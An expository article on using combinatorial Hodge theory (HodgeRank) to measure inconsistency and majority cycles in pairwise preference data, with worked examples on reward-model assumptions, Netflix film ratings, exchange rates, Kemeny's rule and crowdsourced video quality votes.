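# Detecting inconsistency and cycles in human preference datasets with graph decompositions

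## How pairwise judgements become a graph, and how the graph splits

Pairwise preference data record choices between two items at a time. A rater compares two videos, photographs or chatbot answers and marks the better one, without scoring either. Tennis tournaments and wine tastings produce the same kind of data. People usually collect such data to rank the items, or to give each item a score that implies a ranking, but the result may fit the judgements badly. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking agrees with all three majorities. This loop is called a majority cycle. Scores can also fit badly without a cycle, when the strength of the preference for A over C differs from the sum of the strengths for A over B and B over C.

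Combinatorial Hodge theory, a piece of linear algebra on graphs, measures the misfit by splitting a set of pairwise preferences into a part that one score per item reproduces exactly and a cyclic part that no choice of scores can reproduce. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) applied the method to ranking problems. They argued that a ranking alone gives an incomplete picture of the data and should come with a "certificate of reliability", for which they used the size of the cyclic part.

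### Scores and reward models

The fit matters in chatbot training, for example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical preference dataset as a long list of triples, each containing a prompt, the answer that a rater preferred and the answer that the rater rejected. Developers use this list to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single number, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open dataset of human judgements, describes a conventional reward model made from a Llama language model with 70 billion parameters and one added layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a number. Some newer reward models write a critique of the answer before giving it a score.

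Behind most of these systems stands the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a rater prefers item i to item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as the exponential of a score s, and the chance becomes a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

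P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))))

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting the scores to a dataset as "logistic regression on reward differences".

In this model, the rates at which raters prefer A to B and B to C determine the rate at which they prefer A to C. If raters prefer A to B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's score is about 1.1 above B's. If they prefer B to C at the same rate, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so under the model they must prefer A to C nine times out of ten. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that a single reward determines human preference, and adds that preferences may differ from rater to rater. A fitting program will return scores whether or not the assumption holds.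 Testing the assumption requires examining the variation in the data that the scores don't explain, and for that the data need a different form.

### From votes to an edge flow

The comparison graph has a point for each item and a line, called an edge, between any two items that at least one rater compared with each other. In most real datasets, many of the possible edges are missing because nobody has time to compare every pair.

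Next, put a number on each edge to say how strongly raters preferred one end to the other. Write Y(i, j) for the number, positive when i did better. Reading the pair backwards flips the sign, so Y(j, i) = −Y(i, j). A full set of such numbers is an edge flow. (Jiang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that a positive number favours j. Nothing depends on the choice as long as one sticks to it.)

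There are several ways to turn votes into edge values. Let p be the share of votes for i over j. Xu, Huang and colleagues, in *HodgeRank on Random Graphs for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, list these among others:

- the margin, 2p − 1, which is wins minus losses divided by the number of votes;
- the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is the scale of the Bradley–Terry model;
- the angular transform, arcsin(2p − 1), whose random error depends, in large samples, on the number of votes and hardly at all on p.

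| Votes for i and j | Margin | Log-odds | Angular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 7 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 15 to 5 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| 18 to 2 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.93 |
| 20 to 0 | 1.00 | infinite | 1.57 |

Ties are easy to handle on the margin scale. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which compares ways of ranking language models, counts them as votes in the denominator and otherwise ignores them. Unanimous votes are a problem on the log-odds scale because they produce infinite values, and they are common in small samples.

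Whether votes count as consistent depends on the scale, so any reported amount of inconsistency needs to name the scale used. Suppose the votes are 15 to 5 for A over B, 15 to 5 for B over C and 18 to 2 for A over C. The odds are 3, 3 and 9, which fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly because 3 times 3 is 9. On the log-odds scale, the two steps from A to C therefore add up to the direct comparison. On the margin scale, the two steps are 0.5 each and add up to 1.0, but the direct comparison gives 0.8, so the same votes are slightly inconsistent.

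Pooling votes also hides disagreement about a single pair. When ten raters prefer A and ten prefer B, the edge has a value of zero, just as if all twenty had been indifferent, so the disagreement does not appear as inconsistency. Disagreement across several pairs, however, can create a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three items A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then in the pooled votes A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century, and it is why Jiang and colleagues warn against treating cycles as mere error. They add that one person can produce the same kind of cycle by judging on several criteria at once.

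### Gradient, curl and divergence

Three operations on the graph, with names from vector calculus, do the rest of the work.

The gradient turns item scores into an edge flow by giving each edge the difference s(i) − s(j) between the scores of its two items. If the scores are heights, the edge values are the climbs between neighbouring places. A walk that returns to its starting point goes up as much as it goes down, so an edge flow that comes from scores sums to zero around every loop. Conversely, if an edge flow sums to zero around every loop, then all paths between two items give the same total, so one can give a starting item any score and compute the others by adding edge values along a path.

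The curl checks this property on the smallest possible loop. For three items that raters compared in all three pairings, it is

curl(i, j, k) = Y(i, j) + Y(j, k) + Y(k, i)

and it is zero when the three judgements fit together.

An item's divergence is the weighted sum of the values on its edges, with each edge normally weighted by its number of votes. On the margin scale, this is the item's total wins minus its total losses.

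By the decomposition theorem, every edge flow can be written in exactly one way as the sum of three components. The gradient component consists of score differences. The curl component, called local inconsistency, is a combination of flows around triangles. The harmonic component, called global inconsistency, has zero curl on every triangle and zero divergence at every item, but it can still circulate around longer loops that no triangles fill. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with a ring of six items in which every triangle is consistent but the preferences around the whole ring form a cycle.

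This can be proved with ordinary linear algebra, without deep topology. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, derives the theorem from the fact that the product of two matrices is zero. Here, this means that the curl of a gradient is always zero, because (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. The split follows, and its three pieces are at right angles to each other in the space of edge flows.

The components are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared size of an edge flow (the sum over edges of weight times squared value) equals the sum of the squared sizes of its components. Each component therefore accounts for a percentage of the flow's squared size. The curl and harmonic components together make up the cyclic residual, and the inconsistency share is the residual's squared size divided by that of the whole edge flow. Xu and colleagues use this ratio to measure total inconsistency.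 For the three raters in Condorcet's paradox, it is 100% because the best scores are all equal, so the votes are entirely cyclic.

### Computing the pieces

The scores come first. They are the ones that bring the score differences as close as possible to the edge values, in the sense of weighted least squares. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation for each item i:

sum over j of w(i, j) · (s(i) − s(j)) = sum over j of w(i, j) · Y(i, j)

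Here w(i, j) is the number of votes on the pair (i, j), and j runs over the items that raters compared with i. The matrix on the left is the graph Laplacian, which has each item's total number of votes on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's vote count elsewhere. The right side is the divergence. Solving the equation gives scores whose predicted net wins for each item match its net wins in the votes. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so one usually chooses scores that sum to zero.

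With the scores in hand, the remaining steps are short:

1. Take the score differences on every edge. They are the gradient component.
2. Subtract them from the edge flow. What remains is the cyclic residual.
3. Find the combination of triangle flows that comes closest to the residual, again by least squares. It is the curl component.
4. Subtract once more. The remainder is the harmonic component.

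The residual is cyclic because of the subtraction in step 2. The scores account for every item's net wins, so in the residual each item wins exactly as much as it loses, and all flow into a point also flows out.

HodgeRank ranks items by these scores and uses the residual to check the ranking. When raters have compared every pair equally often, it reduces to the Borda count, an old voting rule that orders items by their average margin. HodgeRank extends this rule to data with missing comparisons. Jiang and colleagues estimate that computing the scores takes on the order of n³ operations for n items. Kemeny's rule, the alternative they discuss most, picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes, which is intractable to compute for large n. HodgeRank's triangle step can be much slower than computing the scores, taking up to the order of n⁹ operations because a dense graph may contain around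 n³ triangles, but it isn't needed to find the inconsistency share.

### How many cycles a graph can hold

How much inconsistency can turn up depends on the graph before anyone has voted. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, a study of cyclic competition in tournaments, count the possibilities with a simple construction. Start with a connected graph and keep just enough edges to link all the items without closing any loop. For m items this takes m − 1 edges. Now put the other edges back one at a time. Each of them closes one new loop, and every loop in the graph is a combination of these. The number of independent cycles is therefore

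edges − items + connected pieces

where the last term is 1 if the graph hangs together.

If a comparison graph has no loops, the residual is zero whatever the raters' preferences are. Suppose a study compares nine new products with one established product but never with each other. Its graph has ten items, nine edges and no loops, so scores will reproduce the nine edge values exactly. The inconsistency share will be 0% even if the raters would have contradicted themselves when asked about the other 36 pairs, so this result is not evidence that their preferences are consistent.

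In a dense graph, by contrast, noise alone can produce a large cyclic part. Strang and colleagues calculate the expected sizes when the edge values are independent random errors of equal variance. The errors spread evenly over all the available dimensions, so the expected size of the cyclic part, divided by the expected total, equals the number of independent cycles divided by the number of edges. Ten items compared in all 45 pairs give 36 independent cycles, so replacing the votes with coin tosses would produce an inconsistency share of roughly 80%. A share of 40% would therefore be well below what chance gives, though it would look alarming to a newcomer.

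### Five items, twenty votes a pair

For example, suppose raters compare five items, A to E, and cast 20 votes on each of six pairs. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to D by 15 votes to 5 in each case. They prefer A to D by 13 to 7, B to E by 16 to 4 and A to E by 18 to 2. Nobody compares A with C, B with D, or E with C or D.

The graph has six edges, five items and one connected component, so it has 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 independent cycles. One is the triangle A, B, E, and the other is the four-item loop A, B, C, D, which has no diagonal to divide it into triangles.

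Dividing by the 20 votes puts the equation for A on the margin scale, as 3s(A) − s(B) − s(D) − s(E) = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8. The equations for the other four items have the same form, and solving all five gives scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4 for A to E. In the triangle step, the curl of A, B, E is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.3, which gives a flow of 0.1 on each of the three edges.

| Pair | Votes | Edge flow | Gradient | Curl | Harmonic |
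|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 15 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 15 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C over D | 15 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A over D | 13 to 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| B over E | 16 to 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A over E | 18 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of squares | | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The squared sizes are 1.48 for the gradient component, 0.03 for the curl component and 0.33 for the harmonic component, which add up to 1.84. The curl and harmonic components together make up the inconsistency share, which is 0.36/1.84, or just under 20%. If the judgements on this graph were made by coin toss, the share would be about a third. The share is about 17% on the log-odds scale and about 18% on the angular scale, so the choice of scale matters little here.

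These votes contain no majority cycle. The order A, B, C, D, E agrees with all six majorities, and HodgeRank finds that order, but its scores get the strength of the preferences wrong. Three clear preferences in a row, from A down to D, should add up to a very lopsided vote between A and D, yet that vote was the closest of the six. The least-squares scores are a compromise that predicts 12 to 8 on each of the three steps, where raters voted 15 to 5, and 16 to 4 for A over D, where raters voted 13 to 7.

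The small curl in the triangle matters less than it might seem. For A over E to match the other two sides on the margin scale, its margin would have to be 1.1, but a margin cannot exceed 1. On the log-odds scale, the required odds are 3 × 4 = 12 to 1. The closest possible split with 20 votes is 18 to 2, so the triangle is as consistent as its sample size allows.

If we change only the edge between A and D, so that D beats A by 15 to 5, the graph has a majority cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, all by the same margin. The total squared size is now 2.00. The gradient component accounts for about 49% of it, the harmonic component for about 49% and the curl component for the remaining 1.5%.

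The new scores are 0.17 for A, 0.15 for D, 0.13 for C, 0.11 for B and −0.56 for E. Nearly all of the gradient component is on the two edges that lead to E, so the scores show only that E is worse than A and B. They still produce a complete ranking, A, D, C, B, E, but it contradicts three of the six majorities, while the old order A, B, C, D, E contradicts only one. The residual reveals this poor fit, but the ranking alone does not.

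In both versions the large cyclic piece is harmonic, which reflects the pairs that raters skipped as much as anything "global" about their preferences. Had they also compared A with C, the four-item loop would have split into the triangles A, B, C and A, C, D, and all the inconsistency would have counted as curl. When every pair is compared, the harmonic component is always zero. Strang and colleagues see no fundamental difference between cycles on triangles and cycles on longer loops, so they put everything cyclic into one component. They object to a curl that covers only triangles, because it would be zero for four competitors in a ring even if each beat the next 99% of the time.

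The distinction between local and global inconsistency can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Their votes would have a large curl component and a small harmonic one, so the ranking would be reliable between the groups but unreliable within each. This interpretation is reasonable when raters have compared most of the pairs. When the graph is sparse, whether an inconsistency is labelled "local" or "global" may depend mostly on which pairs the study included.

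### Inconsistency and intransitivity

The original votes give a consistent order, but the strengths of preference don't add up, which is called cardinal inconsistency. After the change, the preferences form a cycle, which is called intransitivity. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) gives an everyday example of cardinal inconsistency. Someone says that price is twice as important as speed, and speed three times as important as looks, so price should be six times as important as looks. If the person instead says it is three times as important, these ratios are inconsistent, but they still give the order price, speed, looks.

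*An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) points out that intransitivity always implies cardinal inconsistency, but not the reverse. In a majority cycle, every edge flow value around the loop is positive, so the sum cannot be zero. The sum can also be nonzero when some values are not positive, so a loop can be cardinally inconsistent without being a majority cycle.

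A large residual therefore does not prove that a cycle exists, nor does a small one rule it out. In an example from Strang and colleagues, three competitors who beat each other in a circle 51% of the time form a cycle, but the cyclic component has a size of only 0.07 on the log-odds scale. In another, A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, while A beats C only 51% of the time. There is no cycle, yet the cyclic component has a size of about 5.3. Counting cycles would flag the first case but miss the much larger inconsistency in the second.

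*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) gives the threshold a curl must exceed for a triangle to be a cycle. If raters prefer i to j and j to k, the three form a cycle exactly when the curl exceeds Y(i, j) + Y(j, k). In the triangle A, B, E the curl is 0.3 and the threshold is 1.1, so there is no cycle. Xu and colleagues use the relative curl, which needs no threshold. It is the absolute value of the sum around the triangle, divided by the sum of the absolute values, and it equals 1 when the triangle is a cycle and is smaller otherwise. The same ratio works for longer loops. For A, B, C, D it is 1.2/1.8, or two thirds, in the original votes, and 1 after D beats A.

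Preferences can also be transitive to different degrees, from a bare ordering up to the full Bradley–Terry model. Suppose most raters prefer i to j and j to k. Okahara and colleagues distinguish three forms of stochastic transitivity by the share of votes that i must receive over k. The weak form requires at least half, the moderate form at least the smaller of the other two majorities, and the strong form at least the larger. The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong form. The original votes in the example fail even the moderate form, because each step from A to D has 75% of the votes but A over D has only 65%. Data can therefore be free of cycles and still be far from what a reward model assumes. With only twenty votes, however, the 65% could be due to chance, since a pair with a true rate of 75% yields 13 wins or fewer about one time in five.

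Kendall and Smith devised an older measure, the coefficient of consistency, for a judge who compares every pair once. It divides the number of circular triads (sets of three items that form a cycle) by the largest number possible and subtracts the result from 1. It does not account for how strong each preference is. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) apply the coefficient to language models that set priorities among homeless households and emergency patients. They warn that a high value does not prove that a judge is dependable, since a judge who drew a new random order every day would score a perfect 1 each time.

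Pokharel and colleagues correctly describe the coefficient as a summary of the curl, but they also say that a value near 1 means the curl is negligible, which is false when each edge carries a single vote, +1 or −1. A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C is consistent, yet the curl around that triangle is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For n items and T circular triads, the squared size of the curl component is (n − 1)(n − 2)/6 + 8T/n. When T is zero, the inconsistency share is still (n − 2)/(3n), which is 20% for five items and approaches a third as n grows. A consistent judge gets this score because a single vote cannot record that A beats E by more than it beats B.

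## Six Netflix films: finding the pair that cannot be ranked

Star ratings indicate how much better one item is than another, which a single vote does not. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried HodgeRank on film ratings from Netflix, which had released ratings of about 17,000 films for a prediction contest. Some 480,000 customers gave the ratings over the 74 months from November 1999 to December 2005. The average customer rated 209 films, so about 99% of the possible ratings are missing. But for all but 0.22% of pairs of films, at least one customer rated both, so the comparison graph is almost complete.

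Ranking the films by average rating can mislead, because the averages drifted over the years. Four stars in 2000 may not mean the same as four stars in 2005, and a film that collected most of its ratings in a generous period would gain from it. To study this drift, Jiang and colleagues kept only films that customers had rated in all 74 months. Of the 25 that qualified, they analysed six whose averages had clearly moved. The averages for *Shakespeare in Love*, *Witness* and *October Sky* had fallen, while those for *The Waterboy*, *Interview with the Vampire* and *Dune* had risen.

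### From stars to edge values

For each pair of films they used only customers who rated both in the same month, and compared each customer's two ratings with each other. Anything that raises or lowers both ratings equally then cancels out. They computed the edge values in three ways:

- the star difference, averaged over customers;
- the log ratio, which is the average difference between the logarithms of the ratings;
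- the margin, which counts only which of the two films each customer rated higher.

A customer who gives two films 5 and 4 stars adds 1 to the total on the first scale, 0.22 on the second and 1 on the third. Ratings of 2 and 1 add 1, 0.69 and 1 on the same scales. Jiang and colleagues also tried log-odds but left them out because the results were poor.

Some drift remains even when films are compared within the same month. Three of the films fell over the period and three rose, so the difference between a falling film and a rising one changed, and the edge value averages over that change.

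Customers rated films one at a time, so one customer's star differences within a month always add up: if A is two stars above B and B is one star above C, A is three stars above C. If every customer had rated all six films in the same month, the average differences would also add up, and the cyclic residual would be zero on the first two scales. Any residual on those scales therefore arises because different customers, or the same customers in different months, rated different pairs, not because raters contradict themselves. The margin scale ignores the size of each difference, so it can leave a residual even with complete ratings.

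### Three rankings and an outside index

For an outside reference, Jiang and colleagues used scores from the Movie Review Query Engine, an online directory of film reviews. The table gives each film's rank, with its score in brackets.

| Film | Review index | Margin | Log ratio | Star difference | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shakespeare in Love* | 1 (85) | 1 (0.138) | 2 (0.0781) | 1 (0.247) | 2 (3.87) |
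| *Witness* | 2 (77) | 3 (0.107) | 1 (0.0883) | 2 (0.217) | 3 (3.86) |
| *October Sky* | 3 (76) | 2 (0.111) | 3 (0.0775) | 3 (0.213) | 1 (3.93) |
| *The Waterboy* | 4 (66) | 6 (−0.252) | 6 (−0.1624) | 6 (−0.464) | 6 (3.38) |
| *Interview with the Vampire* | 5 (65) | 4 (−0.012) | 4 (−0.0121) | 4 (−0.031) | 4 (3.71) |
| *Dune* | 6 (44) | 5 (−0.092) | 5 (−0.0693) | 5 (−0.183) | 5 (3.49) |
| Pairs ordered differently from the index, of 15 | | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
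| Inconsistency share | | 0.30% | 1.15% | 0.77% | |

Jiang and colleagues consider the margin ranking the best of the three because its inconsistency share is the smallest. They add that it is quite different from the ranking by mean rating and predicts the review index better. The table gives only weak support for these claims. The margin ranking differs from the ranking by mean rating in a single pair, *Shakespeare in Love* and *October Sky*. It also disagrees with the index on three pairs, while the star-difference ranking disagrees on only two despite its larger inconsistency share. A small share means that the edge values nearly add up on the chosen scale, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right. With only six films, picked because their averages drifted, a difference of one or two pairs is little evidence either way.

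Jiang and colleagues call the inconsistency share the cyclicity ratio, but define it the same way. Their preprint lists the values as 0.77, 1.15 and 0.30 with no unit. A ratio of 1.15 is impossible, because the residual can't be larger than the whole flow. The published version, from 2011, labels the same row as percentages, so 1.15 means 1.15%.

The residual shares are tiny percentages. Six films compared in all 15 pairs allow 10 independent cycles, so random edge values would give a residual share of about two thirds. The residual is all curl because a complete graph has no harmonic component.

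### *Witness* or *October Sky*?

A residual of about 1% could still matter for two films with almost equal scores. To find such pairs, Jiang and colleagues compare the curl of each triangle with the score gap on each of its edges:

relative curl = curl(i, j, k) / (3 · (s(i) − s(j)))

The 3 in the denominator spreads the triangle's mismatch evenly over its three edges. If the ratio is above 1 in absolute value, the cyclic flow along the edge is larger than the score gap, and the order of the two films is in doubt. Xu and colleagues use the same name for a different ratio, which compares the curl with the triangle's edge values and never exceeds 1.

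Six films form 20 triangles with three edges each, which makes 60 relative curls. Only two exceed 1, and both are for the edge between *Witness* and *October Sky*. The value is 3.60 in the triangle with *The Waterboy* and 4.13 in the triangle with *Interview with the Vampire*. Multiplying each value by 3 gives the difference between comparing the two films directly and comparing them through the third film, as a multiple of the gap between the two films' scores. The difference is almost 11 times the gap through *The Waterboy* and more than 12 times the gap through *Interview with the Vampire*. Jiang and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*, and note that it changes from one ranking method to another.

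The ratios are large mainly because the gap between *Witness* and *October Sky* is so small. The customers who compared these films had no clear favourite between the two, and the films are only 0.004 apart on both the star-difference and the margin scale. The curls are therefore only about 0.04 and 0.05 on either scale. Neither triangle is likely to be a majority cycle, because both films score well above the third film in each triangle.

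One could have guessed this from the scores alone, but the relative curl adds a standard for when two scores are too close to rank. *Shakespeare in Love* and *Witness* are also close, about 0.03 apart on the same two scales, but no triangle has a mismatch big enough to put their order in doubt. The log-ratio ranking still reverses them, so a pair that passes the test on one scale may change places on another. The closest pair on the log-ratio scale is *Shakespeare in Love* and *October Sky*, only 0.0006 apart. Jiang and colleagues don't say which scale their two relative curls come from. They also don't give a margin of error for the scores, so the test can't distinguish a real tie from a gap that more ratings would have settled.

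### Exchange rates as a control

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ran the method on data that a single score per item should fully explain. They took the exchange rates between seven currencies from Yahoo! Finance on 6 November 2007 and used the logarithm of each rate as the edge value. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the curl of a triangle is zero when changing money through a third currency gives the same result as changing it directly. One dollar bought 0.6869 euros, and one euro bought 0.6974 pounds. A dollar changed through euros therefore bought 0.4790 pounds, the same as at the direct rate.

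The curl was zero on every triangle, to machine precision. With all 21 pairs present there is no harmonic component either, so no loop of exchanges would have made a profit. The scores amount to a price for each currency, such as 1.7097 for the dollar and 2.4890 for the euro. Dividing the dollar's price by the euro's recovers the exchange rate of 0.6869.

This shows that the method finds no inconsistency where there is none. It is weaker evidence about currency markets, because an online converter may well calculate all its rates from one list of prices, which would guarantee that they are consistent. In a real market, traders who spot a profitable loop exploit it until the profit disappears, but no comparable process makes film ratings consistent.

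### Reversing the fewest votes

Kemeny's rule, which dates from 1959, picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Jiang and colleagues show that it is closely related to HodgeRank. If each vote is written as +1 or −1, both methods choose fitted values that minimise the sum of squared differences from the votes. HodgeRank's fitted values can be any differences between item scores, while those of Kemeny's rule must be +1 or −1, as set by some order of the items. Under Kemeny's rule, each squared difference is therefore 0 where the order agrees with the vote and 4 where it does not, so the sum is four times the number of contradicted votes.

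This restriction makes the problem much harder. Score differences form a linear space, so one can set the derivatives to zero and solve a system of linear equations. This method does not work for orders, because the average of two orders is generally not an order. A computer can quickly check all 720 possible orders of six films, but the 25 films with ratings in every month have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible orders. There are better methods than checking every order, but the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of items unless P equals NP.

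Kemeny's rule can also be stated in terms of cycles. In a graph of the pairs, an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each pair, weighted by the winner's lead in votes. Any order contradicts at least the minority's votes on each pair, and where it goes against a majority, it contradicts additional votes equal to the lead. Finding the best order therefore means finding the set of arrows with the least total weight that, when reversed, removes every cycle. Computer scientists call this a minimum feedback arc set.

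In the second version of the previous section's five-item example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 15 votes to 5. Reversing any one of these four arrows breaks the loop and overrules a majority of 10 votes. Kemeny's rule therefore accepts A, B, C, D as an order for these four items, but it equally accepts B, C, D, A, which moves A from first to last. HodgeRank's order overrules three of the majorities, a total of 30 votes, but its nearly equal scores for the four items show that the order means little.

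Finding the Kemeny order is easy for one or two complete rankings and NP-hard for every fixed number from three up. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled this question, which had been open for 25 years. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, and Peters simplified it with the help of AI models. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) independently proved the three-ranking case. It also showed that if more than two thirds of the rankings agree on the order of each pair, the majorities contain no cycle and their order is the Kemeny order. When more than two thirds put A above B and more than two thirds put B above C, more than a third must do both, and so put A above C. Fewer than two thirds can then put C above A, so the majority for that pair must put A above C.

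Good approximations are easier to find. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) gave a polynomial-time method for the case where every pair has been compared. It can get as close to the best order as desired, but closer approximations take longer. *Minimum Weighted Feedback Arc Sets* (2024) reports that simple algorithms for breaking cycles were faster than ranking methods based on machine learning and produced better rankings. Computing time alone is therefore not a decisive reason to choose HodgeRank.

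### What Kemeny's rule guarantees

With complete data the HodgeRank scores have a simple formula. If every pair has the same number of votes and the scores sum to zero, the equation for item i reduces to

s(i) = (1/n) · (sum over j of Y(i, j))

On the margin scale, this gives the same order as the Borda count, which awards n − 1 points for each first place, n − 2 for each second place, and so on. The order can differ from the one Kemeny's rule gives, for example when three raters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A.

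| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| HodgeRank score | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.40 |
| Head-to-head results | beats B and C, 3 to 2 each | loses to A, beats C 5 to 0 | loses to both |

Borda and HodgeRank put B first, although A beats both B and C. Kemeny's rule ranks them A, B, C, which contradicts four votes, while B, A, C contradicts five. Kemeny's rule always puts an item that beats every other item first. The Borda count guarantees only that such an item will finish above one that loses to every other item.

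Kemeny's rule is also more stable when items are removed. Removing C from the example changes HodgeRank's top item from B to A, because B's lead came from its 5 to 0 win over C. Removing the first or last item of a Kemeny order never changes the order of the rest, but removing one from the middle can. If A beats B and B beats C by wide margins, and C narrowly beats A, the Kemeny order is A, B, C, but without B it becomes C, A.

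The two rules can diverge only within limits. Saari and Merlin (2000) proved in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* that the Borda count always places Kemeny's winner above Kemeny's loser, and that Kemeny's rule always places Borda's winner above Borda's loser. Jiang and colleagues note that the two orders can otherwise differ in any way. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra found another limit in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*. Ordering items by their total share of the votes, which amounts to the Borda count, contradicts at most five times as many votes as the best order does, and some cases come arbitrarily close to that bound.

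The choice between the rules depends on whether the cyclic part should affect the ranking. In the example, the scores put B ahead of A by 0.13. The residual is a flow of 0.33 from A to B to C and back to A, and adding it on the edge between A and B turns B's lead into a 0.20 win for A. HodgeRank removes this flow before ranking, while Kemeny's rule includes it. Saari and Merlin object that Kemeny's rule achieves its consistency by partly disregarding the assumption that each voter is rational. A defender of the rule can reply that A did beat B in the actual vote.

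The older method detects less of the inconsistency in the data, though. The votes in this example contain no majority cycle, so there is no arrow to reverse, even though the inconsistency share is 31%. Similarly, a search for votes to reverse will miss the two triangles for *Witness* and *October Sky* if those triangles are not majority cycles.

### Cycles as information

In the preprint, Jiang and colleagues write that a large cyclic part is "an integral part of the ranking data", and that the scores should then not be considered more informative than the cycles. They respond in the same way to the impossibility theorems of Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, which show that no voting rule can meet certain reasonable conditions at once. HodgeRank isn't guaranteed to produce a meaningful ranking for every dataset, and the size of the residual shows when to abandon the ranking.

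They also suggest a use for the residual that they did not try. Customers with similar tastes should produce a small inconsistency share, so one could look for such groups by splitting the raters until the share within each group is low. By the same reasoning, a large share in the pooled data may mean that the graph combines several groups with different tastes. This interpretation can't be tested on the film data or the exchange rates, because the cyclic part is about 1% at most in the film data and zero in the exchange rates.

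## Video quality judgements: what sparse comparisons do to the result

The six Netflix films formed a complete graph, with ratings for every pair. Few studies can cover every pair when raters have to compare the items directly. Scoring 16 versions of a video takes a rater 16 judgements, but comparing every pair takes 120. To find out how many of these pairs a study could skip, Xu and colleagues collected votes on all of them, then removed pairs and checked how the ranking and the residual changed.

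Xu and colleagues took ten videos from the LIVE database, a public collection for video quality research, with 15 distorted versions of each. According to Osting, Xiong and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs*, the distortions came from MPEG-2 compression, H.264 compression, and simulated transmission over internet and wireless networks. Raters compared only versions of the same video, which gives 120 pairs per video and 1,200 in total. Each comparison took 30 to 40 seconds, so a full round would have taken one person 10 to 14 hours. They therefore split each round into 30 sessions of 40 pairs, in random order.

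In total, 209 raters made 41,800 comparisons, an average of 200 each. Xu and colleagues discarded 3,400 as inconsistent or invalid. The remaining 38,400 amount to 32 complete rounds, or 32 votes on every pair.

The paper doesn't give an exact rule for discarding data, but it does give an example. Among ten raters who judged versions of the first video, two had far higher inconsistency shares than the rest, and their records suggested carelessness or a noisy environment. Removing such raters lowers the inconsistency of the remaining data, so the results below describe a cleaned dataset. The raters' shares are also hard to compare because each rater judged only some of the pairs, and someone whose pairs form few loops has little opportunity to be inconsistent.

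Xu and colleagues computed the edge values on the three scales described earlier and on a fourth based on the normal distribution. The angular transform gave the smallest inconsistency share, with a mean of 16.1% over the ten videos, and the margin gave the second smallest, which was only slightly larger.

### The votes on reference 1

*Robust Statistical Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2014), which looks for individual unreliable votes, includes the full table of votes for reference 1, one of the ten videos. The excerpt below covers seven of the 16 versions. Each cell gives the number of raters, out of 32, who preferred the row's version to the column's.

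| Version | Score | 9 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.53 | – | 22 | 20 | 14 | 23 | 23 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 10 | – | 22 | 11 | 21 | 29 | 23 |
| 13 | 0.39 | 12 | 10 | – | 18 | 22 | 23 | 27 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 18 | 21 | 14 | – | 21 | 14 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 11 | – | 25 | 14 |
| 11 | 0.21 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 7 | – | 22 |
| 14 | 0.16 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 16 | 18 | 10 | – |

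Version 1 ranks first. It received 443 of the 480 votes in its comparisons, and its margins add up to (443 − 37)/32 = 12.69. Dividing by the 16 versions gives its score of 0.79. Version 2 ranks last, with a score of −0.72.

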